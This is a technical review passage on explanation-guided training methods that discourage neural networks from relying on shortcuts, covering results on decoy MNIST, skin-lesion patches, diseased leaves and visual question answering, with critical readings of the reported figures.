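Masks work best when the disfavoured feature has its own pixels. Rieger and colleagues built ColorMNIST to test a case where the disfavoured feature, colour, is in the same pixels as the digit's shape, so marking those pixels as irrelevant would rule out both. Each digit class has its own colour in the training images, and the test images have the colours inverted.

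Contextual decomposition can get round this problem by separating what a pixel contributes alone from what it contributes together with others. Because a single pixel has a colour but no shape, Rieger and colleagues penalised only the contributions of individual pixels, sampled from the places where digits usually appear, and not those of groups.

The unguided network scored 0.2% on the test, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the inverted colours misled it. CDEP raised the score to 31.0%. With the gradient penalty, it stayed at 0.2%. Expected gradients, a method that averages gradients over points between an input and other examples, reached 10.0%, but only because the network gave the same answer every time. CDEP changed what the network relied on, but the network still got more than two-thirds of the digits wrong, and converting the images to greyscale would have removed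 the problem.

On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut has its own pixels, the gradient penalty did at least as well as the newer methods. It reached 99.0%, compared with 97.2% for CDEP, 97.8% for expected gradients and 60.1% without guidance. The choice of attribution method made little difference on this easy task but a large difference on the task with entangled features.

The third test used sentences from film reviews, with a small recurrent network predicting whether each was positive or negative. The researchers planted words in the training sentences that gave away the label:

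| Planted signal | Share of sentences affected | Unguided accuracy | With CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "text" in positive sentences, "video" in negative ones | 100% | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| One of "a" and "the" for each class | 27% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" for positive, "he" for negative | about 2% | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The accuracies are for test sentences where the signal no longer holds. The last row covers only those that contain one of the pronouns, and the improvement there is surprisingly large given how few training sentences had the signal. Rieger and colleagues don't give the accuracy of a network trained on unaltered reviews, so it isn't clear how much of the lost accuracy CDEP recovered.

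### The cost in missed cancers

In 2023, Heo and colleagues repeated the skin test with a small network trained from scratch. They reported accuracy separately for three groups of images, which shows something that a single F1 score hides:

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
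| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% |

The unguided network did badly on benign lesions without a patch, as one would expect if it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. CDEP improved results on those lesions by 16 points, but the share of cancers it recognised fell by 17 points. A doctor would probably reject this trade-off, since a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

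None of the malignant images have patches, so the first and last columns together show how well each network separates benign from malignant lesions when no patch is present. The two columns average 67.8% for the unguided network, 67.2% for CDEP and 65.2% for the gradient penalty. By this measure, neither penalty made the networks better at recognising cancer. The penalties mostly made the networks less likely to call a lesion malignant, and raising the unguided network's threshold for doing so might have had much the same effect.

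Rieger and colleagues reported better results, with a small gain in AUC, which does not depend on the classification threshold. Heo and colleagues think CDEP may have done worse in their tests because they used a different network and measure. The middle column also helps to explain why CDEP did not lose accuracy on the full test set in 2020. Heo and colleagues noticed that the patched images show lesions at a consistently smaller scale, which may make them easy to classify even for a network that ignores the patch.

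### Zero gradient with full reliance

Heo and colleagues' point about squares of different brightness in Decoy MNIST applies to patches too. Let $c$ be the strength of a patch, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and suppose that it adds

$$3c^2 - 2c^3$$

to the network's score for "benign". The gradient of this is $6c(1-c)$, which is zero at $c = 0$ and at $c = 1$. If every training photograph has either a full patch or no patch, the gradient penalty is zero on all of them. Yet adding a patch still raises the score by a full point, so the network relies on it completely.

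The curve is steep only in the middle, where there are no training images. Heo and colleagues extend their argument about weight decay to networks with one hidden layer. For the case where the gradient is exactly zero at the training points, they derive a limit on how far changing the disfavoured features can move the output. This limit grows with the size of the change and with the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay reduces.

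### Perturbing the marked pixels

Heo and colleagues' alternative to strong weight decay is the robust training from their harder Decoy MNIST test. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big)\Big\}$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $m_n$ the mask. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the change $\epsilon$ affects only marked pixels, each by at most $\kappa$. The maximum picks the most damaging change within that limit, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. There is no attribution method in this objective. The choice of a sensible alteration, which Ross and colleagues had wanted to avoid, is reduced to choosing $\kappa$.

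Finding the worst change exactly is too slow for a neural network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The simplest averages the loss over random changes. The second, projected gradient descent, searches for a bad change by following the gradient of the loss uphill in small steps, but it may miss the worst one. The third, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest value each marked pixel could have and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit could have. At the output, it combines the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible scores for the others. This gives a guaranteed limit on how high the loss can go, but the intervals widen at every layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for small networks.

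Random changes work badly when many pixels are marked, as a small regression problem shows. Suppose that $D$ disfavoured features each equal the label exactly, while one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training with random changes of variance 1 to the disfavoured features gives the relevant feature a weight of $K/(D+K)$. With $K = 10$, that weight is 0.91 for one disfavoured feature but only 0.09 for 100, because the random changes average out across the features. The same problem can realistically arise with a coloured patch, which covers many pixels that all give the same information.

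For this reason, Heo and colleagues combined perturbations with the gradient penalty. On the ISIC images, accuracy on the worst of the three groups was 55.9% for the unguided network and 55.2% with random perturbations. It rose to 64.4% with the gradient search and to 67.5% when they added the gradient penalty. The combination also avoided most of the trade-off between groups, with accuracy of 69.6% on benign lesions without a patch and 70.4% on malignant ones. The average of these two figures is 70.0%, about two points higher than for the unguided network, so the combination made the network somewhat better at telling the lesions apart, although it still missed more cancers than the unguided one.

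Heo and colleagues also tested a small part of Salient ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in which people have marked the relevant and irrelevant regions. The gradient penalty cut average accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. Combining the penalty with the gradient search gave 94.6% accuracy and made the network much less sensitive to noise in the irrelevant regions, relative to noise in the relevant ones.

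### Penalising the largest nearby gradient

Ghitu and colleagues returned to explanations in 2025 with an objective they call "robustly right for the right reasons", or R4. It penalises the largest gradient that occurs anywhere near the training image:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert \le \varepsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi)\big\rVert_2$$

The inner maximum is the largest input gradient on the marked pixels that can be produced by a change $\xi$ to those pixels of total size at most $\varepsilon$.

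The patch curve shows how R4 differs from the two earlier approaches. At $c = 1$ the gradient is zero, so the original penalty is zero. When $c$ varies by 0.1 either way, the score changes by only about 0.03, which gives perturbation training very little to correct. R4 searches the same small range, but its penalty is substantial because the gradient reaches 0.66 in size at $c = 1.1$.

If the maximum gradient in the search region is $\delta$, moving the input within that region changes the output by at most $\delta$ times the distance moved. Ghitu and colleagues prove a slightly looser limit, relying partly on the claim that a small gradient implies small curvature. That claim is false in general, but the simpler limit doesn't depend on it. Neither limit covers a test image whose patch lies outside the region, so $\varepsilon$ has to be large enough for the region to include the changes expected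 in practice.

The inner maximum is again too hard to compute exactly, so three versions of the method estimate it differently. Rand-R4 samples random changes and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 climbs towards a bad change in small steps, returning to the allowed region after each one. Both can underestimate the maximum. Cert-R4 always overestimates it, by passing intervals forwards and backwards through the network to bound the gradient, which takes up to four times the usual computation. The formulas for all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the original image, whereas the objective uses the gradient's full size. A linear model's gradient never moves, however heavily the model relies on the patch, so only penalising the full size rules out such a model.

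Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on six datasets:

- Decoy MNIST.
- Decoy DERM, which has skin-lesion images with a coloured square added in one corner.
- Decoy IMDB, which has film reviews that begin with "spielberg" if positive and "jonah" if negative. In the test reviews, one of the two words appears at random.
- The ISIC images.
- Photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, with the background as the shortcut.
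- Salient ImageNet.

For text, they replaced marked words with other misleading words, since adding a small number to a word makes no sense.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, except in the last row, which gives relative core sensitivity. This is higher when a network responds more to the relevant regions than to the irrelevant ones. "Combined" is Heo and colleagues' perturbation method with interval bounds and the gradient penalty.

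| Dataset | Unguided | Gradient penalty | Combined | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Decoy DERM | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Decoy IMDB | 0.1 | 64.7 | – | 74.0 | 83.0 | – |
| ISIC | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Leaves | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| Salient ImageNet | 48.5 | 51.6 | – | 62.4 | 68.5 | – |

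A version of R4 has the best figure in every row, but which version is best varies. The combined method beat Adv-R4 on ISIC and Rand-R4 on the leaves, where Rand-R4's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. A user would have to try several versions and would need test data without the shortcut to choose between them. Cert-R4 has no results for the two datasets that required large pre-trained networks, and its accuracy on the decoy images dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers.

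On ISIC, Rand-R4 also raised average accuracy, from 82.0% to 87.3%, while the older gradient penalty lowered it to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues calculated how much each network's gradient could vary under small changes to the image. With the gradient penalty, the figure was about 0.002 for both the patches and the rest of the image, compared with more than 0.4 for both in the unguided network. The penalty had made the network almost unresponsive to the whole photograph, which may explain the lower accuracy.

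R4's success on ISIC is harder to attribute to its intended mechanism. On Decoy DERM, Cert-R4 made the network's gradients much less changeable on the marked squares (1.3) than on the rest of the image (454), as intended. On ISIC, the two figures were 0.90 and 1.07, so the gradients were nearly as changeable on the patches as elsewhere. Ghitu and colleagues also don't compare R4 with leaving the patched images out of training, the baseline that nearly matched CDEP in 2020.

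### Editing a trained network

A more recent method, presented by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, corrects the network after training. It starts from a few photographs in which someone has covered the patch with skin copied from elsewhere in the image. It runs the patched and cleaned versions through the network and uses feature attribution to find the layer most responsible for the difference in the prediction. It then adjusts that layer's weights so that the patched version produces the same output there as the cleaned one. The adjustment is restricted to a rank-one matrix, designed to change the layer's other responses as little as possible. The method uses attribution only to choose where to edit and doesn't require explanations to match a mask.

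The researchers trained a network on the ISIC images, following Rieger and colleagues' setting, and compared its accuracy on images with and without patches. Before editing, accuracy was 87.5% with patches and 61.5% without, a gap of 26 points. After editing with ten cleaned images, it was 62.5% with patches and 61.0% without. Retraining one layer on twenty cleaned images left a gap of 11.5 points and lowered accuracy without patches to 53.0%.

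The gap measures reliance on the patch more directly than a heat map or an F1 score does. The edit nearly eliminated the gap, while overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80%. But accuracy on the clean images did not improve, so the network had stopped using the patch without learning anything more about the lesions.

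## Diseased leaves and a scientist who corrects the model

The skin-cancer studies started from a shortcut the researchers already knew about. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes one that people discovered only when they looked at a trained network's explanations.

The task was to detect Cercospora leaf spot, a disease that damages sugar beet crops worldwide. The team infected some plants, cut two-centimetre-wide discs from the leaves and laid each on agar, a nutrient jelly. They photographed the discs on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light, including some infrared. This gave 2,410 images, 504 of healthy leaves and 1,906 of infected ones. Only about half of the infected tissue had visible spots.

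A convolutional network trained on these hyperspectral images reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes, so guessing scores 50%). A second network, given only the red, green and blue bands, reached 89%. The 99% seemed suspicious because so many infected leaves looked healthy. The team therefore made Grad-CAM heat maps for the test images and used a clustering algorithm to group similar maps. The hyperspectral network's maps highlighted large areas of tissue for healthy leaves but the agar for infected ones, even those with obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently, so the signal was real, but it would be useless for a plant in a field.

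### The interactive loop

Schramowski and colleagues call their approach explanatory interactive learning. It extends active learning, in which a program picks the examples that would teach a model most and asks a person to label them. Each round has four steps:

1. The program selects an example, often one on which the model is unsure.
2. The model predicts a label, and an attribution method explains the prediction.
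3. A person checks both and corrects them if necessary.
4. The program adds the correction to the training data and retrains the model.

If the label is wrong, the person corrects it and can ignore the explanation. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the features that the explanation should not have highlighted. Ordinary active learning would miss the second kind of error because the person never sees an explanation.

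The person only has to reject bad reasons, which suits this task because even an expert may not know where to look on a leaf in the first days of an infection. But the method depends on faithful explanations. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), which introduced an early version of it, warns that explanations can be arbitrarily bad at the start, when the model has learned very little.

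### Two ways to use a correction

The 2018 method, CAIPI, turns each correction into extra training examples called counterexamples. For every part of the input the person marks as irrelevant, it copies the example several times, changes that part in each copy and keeps the label. The new content can be random, a fixed alternative, or the same part of another example from the same class. The last option wouldn't help with the leaves, because agar from another infected sample would still indicate infection.

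The earlier model with two features shows why counterexamples work. The weights (2, 3) and (5, 0) fitted the training data equally well, although the person wanted the model to ignore the second feature. Suppose the person marks that feature on the positive example (1, 1), and CAIPI adds the copy (1, −1), also labelled positive. The weights (2, 3) give the copy a probability of 0.27 and a prediction loss of 1.31, while (5, 0) give it 0.993 and a loss of 0.007. Ordinary training now favours the right weights. Schramowski and colleagues make the same argument for linear classifiers that separate classes by a wide margin. If two copies $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ both lie exactly on the margin, they have the same score, so

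$$w \cdot (\bar x_1 - \bar x_2) = 0$$

The copies differ only in the marked feature, so its weight must be zero.

The explanation doesn't appear in the loss, so this works for any kind of model. It can also work where the input gradient is zero, as with the signature on the duck photograph, though someone still has to notice the signature first. A copy without the signature gets a probability of only 8% for "waterbird", which gives a prediction loss of 2.6.

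For the leaves, Schramowski and colleagues used a gradient penalty, but moved it from the pixels to the last convolutional layer:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}} \sum_k c_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

Here $h$ is the output of that layer, which Grad-CAM also uses, and $c_k$ is a weight for each class that compensates for the larger number of infected leaves. The rest is the same as in Ross's penalty. One possible weakness is that each cell of the layer's coarse grid responds to a wide area of the image, so a cell over the edge of a leaf can still carry information about the agar beside it.

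### What happened to the leaves

A plant physiologist looked at the explanations and decided the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The mask therefore covered everything outside the leaf in every image. The method is interactive, but here the team simulated the interaction by applying her rule to the whole dataset and retraining the network from its initial weights. They set $\lambda_1$ to 20 after inspecting the resulting heat maps.

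The new maps highlighted only leaf tissue, and on infected leaves they often picked out the spots. Since the team had chosen the penalty weight by looking at such maps, they are weak evidence that the network had changed. A better test would use leaves without the misleading agar, but no such images existed. The team instead replaced the background of the test images with a uniform colour:

| Background in the test images | Unguided | Guided |
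|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average colour of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

Neither uniform colour contains any information about the disease. When the agar was replaced, the unguided network lost 18 or 49 points, depending on the colour, and the guided one lost 8 or 13, so guidance reduced reliance on the agar but may not have eliminated it. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because it is 6 points with one colour and 32 with the other. The colour in the last row mixes leaf and agar, and the unguided network may have failed partly because it had not been trained on leaves against such a background.

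The team tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000 on the network that used only red, green and blue, but none kept the explanations off the background in every training run. The guided hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images lack, and guidance can only move a network to better features if the data contain them.

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2021), in *Correcting Classification*, point out that anyone who knows the irrelevant features before training could simply preprocess the data. Once the physiologist had ruled out the whole background, painting over it in the training images would have been an obvious alternative, so the explanations were most useful for discovering the problem.

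### Clothes and horses

Schramowski and colleagues also tested both kinds of correction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, with the same grey squares as in Decoy MNIST. An unguided network scored 48% on the test images. Adding one counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and adding three or five raised it to 85%, the same score as with Ross's penalty on the pixels. A program supplied the corrections and marked every square correctly.

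On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the shortcut was a source tag in the corner of some horse pictures. With a penalty on the tags, the heat maps no longer highlighted them. Test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%, but that drop alone doesn't show whether the guidance worked.

In 2021, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons*, ran a more direct test while presenting a variant of the penalty based on influence functions. An input gradient treats the trained model as fixed. An influence function estimates how the model itself would change if a training example were slightly different. The exact calculation needs the inverse of a huge matrix of second derivatives, so the researchers replaced this matrix with the identity. They then multiplied each feature's influence by its input gradient and penalised the square of the product. (Their formula also lets a person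 mark favoured features with −1, but the squaring removes the sign, so as written it penalises those too.)

They tested networks on horses and dogs from PASCAL VOC, and on colour images of the leaves. One test randomised the marked region (the tag or the agar), and the other randomised everything else. A network that uses the right features should do well in the first test and badly in the second.

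| Images | What was randomised | Unguided | Gradient penalty | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs | Tag | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs | Everything else | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves | Agar | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves | Everything else | 70% | 54% | 51% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the influence penalty works better, and on the leaves it does. It removed nearly all the accuracy that came from the agar alone, although 62% accuracy from the leaf is still poor. The evidence from the horses and dogs is mixed. The influence penalty gave the best accuracy without the tag, but the network still scored 76% when only the tag was left intact, slightly more than before guidance.

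### Six methods on the same tasks

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides the interactive loop into four modules to compare methods piece by piece. Select chooses the examples, Explain produces the attributions, Obtain collects the person's feedback and converts it into a usable form, and Revise updates the model. All six methods in the comparison selected examples at random and took masks as feedback, so they differed in their Explain and Revise modules.

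HINT rewards the model for matching a mask of the relevant region. Counterexamples add images to the training data, and the other four methods penalise attributions on regions marked as irrelevant. The table gives accuracy on test images where the shortcut does not work, which for the ISIC skin lesions means images without coloured patches.

| Method | Explanation | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions |
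|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | – | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient penalty | Input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence penalty | Influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | Grad-CAM | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | LIME | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

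Without any grey squares, the same network scored 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothes, so the best methods recovered all the lost accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues improved these results by choosing each penalty weight by its accuracy on the shortcut-free test images, which someone applying the methods in practice may not have. No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions, where the shortcut was not artificial.

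The benchmark also includes a "wrong reason" score, which automates the inspection of heat maps. For an image $X$ with mask $M$, it is

$$\text{WR} = \frac{\text{sum}\big(b_\alpha(E) \circ M\big)}{\text{sum}(M)}$$

where $E$ is the attribution map with negative values set to zero and the rest scaled to between 0 and 1. The function $b_\alpha$ turns every pixel above a threshold $\alpha$ into 1 and the rest into 0, and $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score is therefore the share of the marked region that the explanation highlights.

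The score depends heavily on the explanation method used to measure it. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty reduced the score from 23% to 0% when measured with input gradients, which the penalty itself uses. The score fell from 39% to 13% with Grad-CAM and from 60% to 32% with LIME. Scoring a method with the same type of explanation it uses in training therefore exaggerates how well it worked.

The skin lesion results give more reason for caution. The Grad-CAM penalty cut the Grad-CAM score from 35% to 1%, which Friedrich and colleagues take as proof that guidance was useful even though accuracy didn't improve. But they also report that guidance only lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 92.3% on a test set whose benign images all have patches, and left it at 88.4% on the set without patches. Patched lesions may be easier to classify anyway, so the gap between the two sets doesn't measure only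 the network's reliance on patches. Still, guidance almost removed the patches from the heat maps while barely changing the network's accuracy on either set.

### Few corrections and faulty ones

In most of these experiments, every training image had a perfect mask. Friedrich and colleagues also tried fewer masks, and found that the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen to overcome the grey squares, while counterexamples needed considerably more. But counterexamples took less computing time than the gradient and influence penalties. A training run on Decoy MNIST took 96 seconds without guidance, 178 with counterexamples, 492 with the gradient penalty and 1,009 with the influence penalty.

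A scientist usually corrects a model after it has learned the shortcut. To imitate this, the researchers trained networks without guidance for 50 passes through the data and then added guidance. The networks recovered with every method except CDEP and the influence penalty, though accuracy with the gradient penalty dropped sharply before it rose.

Bekkemoen and Langseth's method is designed for this situation. It uses a network whose weights are probability distributions. It treats a mask as evidence that the marked activations in the last convolutional layer should be zero, so it needs no penalty weight. With masks on just 189 images, it raised accuracy on a version of Decoy MNIST from 72.5% to 97.0%.

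On skin lesions, using 292 masks raised balanced accuracy on images without patches from 70.2% to 72.1%. The network recognised more of the benign lesions (64%, up from 50%) but fewer of the cancers (80%, down from 90%), so it missed twice as many cancers. Heo and colleagues later found much the same trade-off with other penalties.

Friedrich and colleagues tested faulty feedback too. Incomplete masks covered only half of the correct region, and arbitrary masks marked a small rectangle that contained neither the square nor the object. The table shows the change in accuracy on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, in percentage points:

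| Method | Correct masks | Incomplete masks | Arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Influence penalty | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

Several of the methods did noticeably worse with incomplete feedback than with correct feedback, although the researchers describe the two as nearly equally good. Counterexamples lost most of their benefit because each copy still contained half of the grey square, whose shade revealed the label. HINT did far better with half of each garment marked than with all of it, which suggests that its failure with correct masks was partly due to tuning.

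An arbitrary mask contains no useful information, so it should leave accuracy roughly unchanged. But with arbitrary masks, the influence penalty made training collapse in some runs, while CDEP gained 12 points. On Decoy MNIST, CDEP gained almost as much from arbitrary masks (17.8 points) as from correct ones (18.2). Its success on these two datasets is therefore poor evidence that it used the person's knowledge.

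### Real people, and a test on gender

Simulated feedback doesn't show how well people would mark the features. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) asked 713 people to review boxes that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face in a blurred photograph. They had six seconds to accept or move each box. The classifier was fictitious, so the study measured the quality of the feedback but not its effect on a model.

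In the first of two experiments, the participants' boxes covered 76% of the face on average, 88% on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. When the original box was wrong, they covered 69% on average, so a penalty on everything outside the corrected box would have treated nearly a third of the face as background. The order in which participants saw good and bad explanations had little effect on their accuracy.

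In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrections can make a model fairer. Their networks classified people in photographs as male or female, and they used existing outlines of each person in place of a user's feedback. In each round, the program chose five images, either those with uncertain predictions or those classified correctly with high confidence.

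With one counterexample for each uncertain image, the share of background pixels that Grad-CAM highlighted fell from 31% to 22%. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.4%, a difference of about two images in a test set of 257. With five counterexamples for each confident image, the highlighted share fell to 18%, but accuracy dropped to 66.1%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy was between 68.4% and 72.4%.

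Satriani and colleagues report that the corrections reduced gender bias, but the evidence is weak. The unguided network's errors were already split 46% to 54% between the two classes, or about 30 errors to 35. The most even split, 51% to 49%, came from a network that highlighted just as much background as the unguided one, so better focus can't explain the improvement. The outlines also included people's clothes, so the corrections did nothing to discourage the network from using clothing to predict gender.

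## Questions about images, and guidance that worked even when it was random

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question about it, and picks an answer from a list of a thousand or more. It can often guess well without the photograph. In one dataset, about 40% of the questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a model can learn to answer "tennis" whatever the photograph shows.

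In the skin lesion and leaf examples, the shortcut was part of the image, so someone could mark it as irrelevant. In VQA, the shortcut is the wording of the question, which the model needs to answer. Researchers therefore rewarded the model for using expected features instead. They collected people's judgements of which part of each photograph holds the answer, and trained the model to depend on that part.

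Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), the test that most of this work used. They grouped the questions in an existing dataset by their opening words and their answer, and put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. For example, all the "what color is the" questions with the answer "white" might go into the training set, and those with the answer "black" into the test set. The second version of VQA-CP has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

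A baseline that always gives the most common training answer for a question's opening words scores 32.1% on the original dataset, VQA v2, but 8.8% on VQA-CP. The strongest model Agrawal and colleagues tried fell from 59.7% on VQA v2 to 36.3% on VQA-CP.

### Ranking regions as people do

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues introduced Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) in *Taking a HINT* (2019). They started from UpDn, a standard model in which an object detector picks out regions of the photograph and describes each as a list of numbers. The model then gives each region an attention weight that depends on the question, combines the regions and predicts an answer.

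The human judgements came from an earlier study in which people saw a blurred photograph and sharpened the parts they needed to answer the question. These attention maps covered about 6% of the data. HINT gives region $k$ the human score

$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the average human attention inside and outside the region. The model's own score for the region, $\alpha_k$, is its sensitivity: the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's numbers, added up.

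Human scores lie between 0 and 1 while sensitivities have no fixed range, so HINT compares only the two rankings. Its loss is

$$\sum_{(r',\,r)\in\mathcal{S}} \big|\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_{r}\big| + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ contains every pair of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order to people. Suppose that people score a banana, a face and a table at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and that the model's sensitivities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The model wrongly ranks the banana below the face (a gap of 0.3) and below the table (0.2), but has the face and the table in the right order. The first part of the loss is therefore 0.5.

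HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%, and on VQA v2 from 62.9% to 63.4%. Applying the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights left VQA-CP accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that a model can attend to the right region and still ignore it in later layers. When they hid regions one at a time, the resulting changes in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

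### Penalising the wrong answer

Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed a problem that HINT does not address. Asked what a man was eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, when he was eating a banana. The banana was the most influential region for the right answer, but it also strongly supported the wrong one.

Their method, SCR, starts with a set of six regions likely to matter. One part of its loss requires the most influential region in the set to affect the correct answer at least as much as any region outside the set. The other part takes up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one and adds

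$$\sum_{a\in\mathcal{B}} w(a)\,\big(S(a, v^*) - S(a_{\text{gt}}, v^*)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of those wrong answers, $a_{\text{gt}}$ is the correct answer, $v^*$ is the most influential region, and $S$ is an answer's sensitivity to that region. The weight $w(a)$ is small when a wrong answer means nearly the same as the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

SCR reached 49.2% on VQA-CP with the human attention maps, and 49.5% with regions taken from people's written explanations of the answers. A version that used no human explanations, only the nouns in the question and answer, reached 48.5%. Its object sets contained just over half of the objects in the human-based sets. The similar scores despite this partial overlap were an early sign that the choice of regions might not matter much.

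### The random-cue control

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether the human scores mattered by retraining HINT and SCR with three kinds of false cue in their place. "Irrelevant" cues replaced each human score $s$ with $1-s$, which rewards the model for depending on the regions that people ignored. The other two kinds gave every region a random score, either fixed throughout training or redrawn at every pass through the data.

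They also tried a penalty that uses no cues. It adds a second prediction loss that treats zero as the correct score for every answer, which penalises the model for any confident answer, right or wrong.

The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. The random cues are the fixed ones, since the changing ones gave almost the same results. The penalty without cues applies to 1% of the training data.

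| Training | VQA-CP test | Yes/no questions | "Other" questions | VQA-CP training set | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random cues | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human cues | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 75.9 | 61.3 |
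| SCR, irrelevant cues | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random cues | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 70.0 | 61.4 |
| Penalty without cues | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 78.0 | 62.6 |

On the VQA-CP test, human cues were no better than false ones. The differences between cue types were not statistically significant for either method, though models guided by any of the cues differed clearly from the unguided model. HINT with human cues and HINT with false cues were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of the test questions.

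Accuracy fell on the VQA-CP training set and on VQA v2, where the training patterns still hold. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on VQA v2, but they had continued training on the whole dataset. When Shrestha and colleagues used only the questions with human cues, as on VQA-CP, accuracy on VQA v2 fell steadily during training.

### Why false cues could help

Almost all the improvement came from yes/no questions. The more common answer to these questions is "no" in the VQA-CP training set but "yes" in the test set. The unguided model got 41.1% of them right, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so anything that weakened its tendency to answer "no" would raise its score. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that HINT and SCR worked by making the model rely less on patterns learned from the training set.

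The penalty without cues supports this in a slightly odd way. If $t$ is the correct score for an answer and $p$ is the model's score, the combined loss with penalty weight $\lambda$ is smallest at

$$p = \frac{t}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, all the scores are halved, so their order stays the same. A flexible model trained all the way to this minimum would therefore give the same answers as before. The gain must come from earlier in training, and Shrestha and colleagues report their results after the eighth pass.

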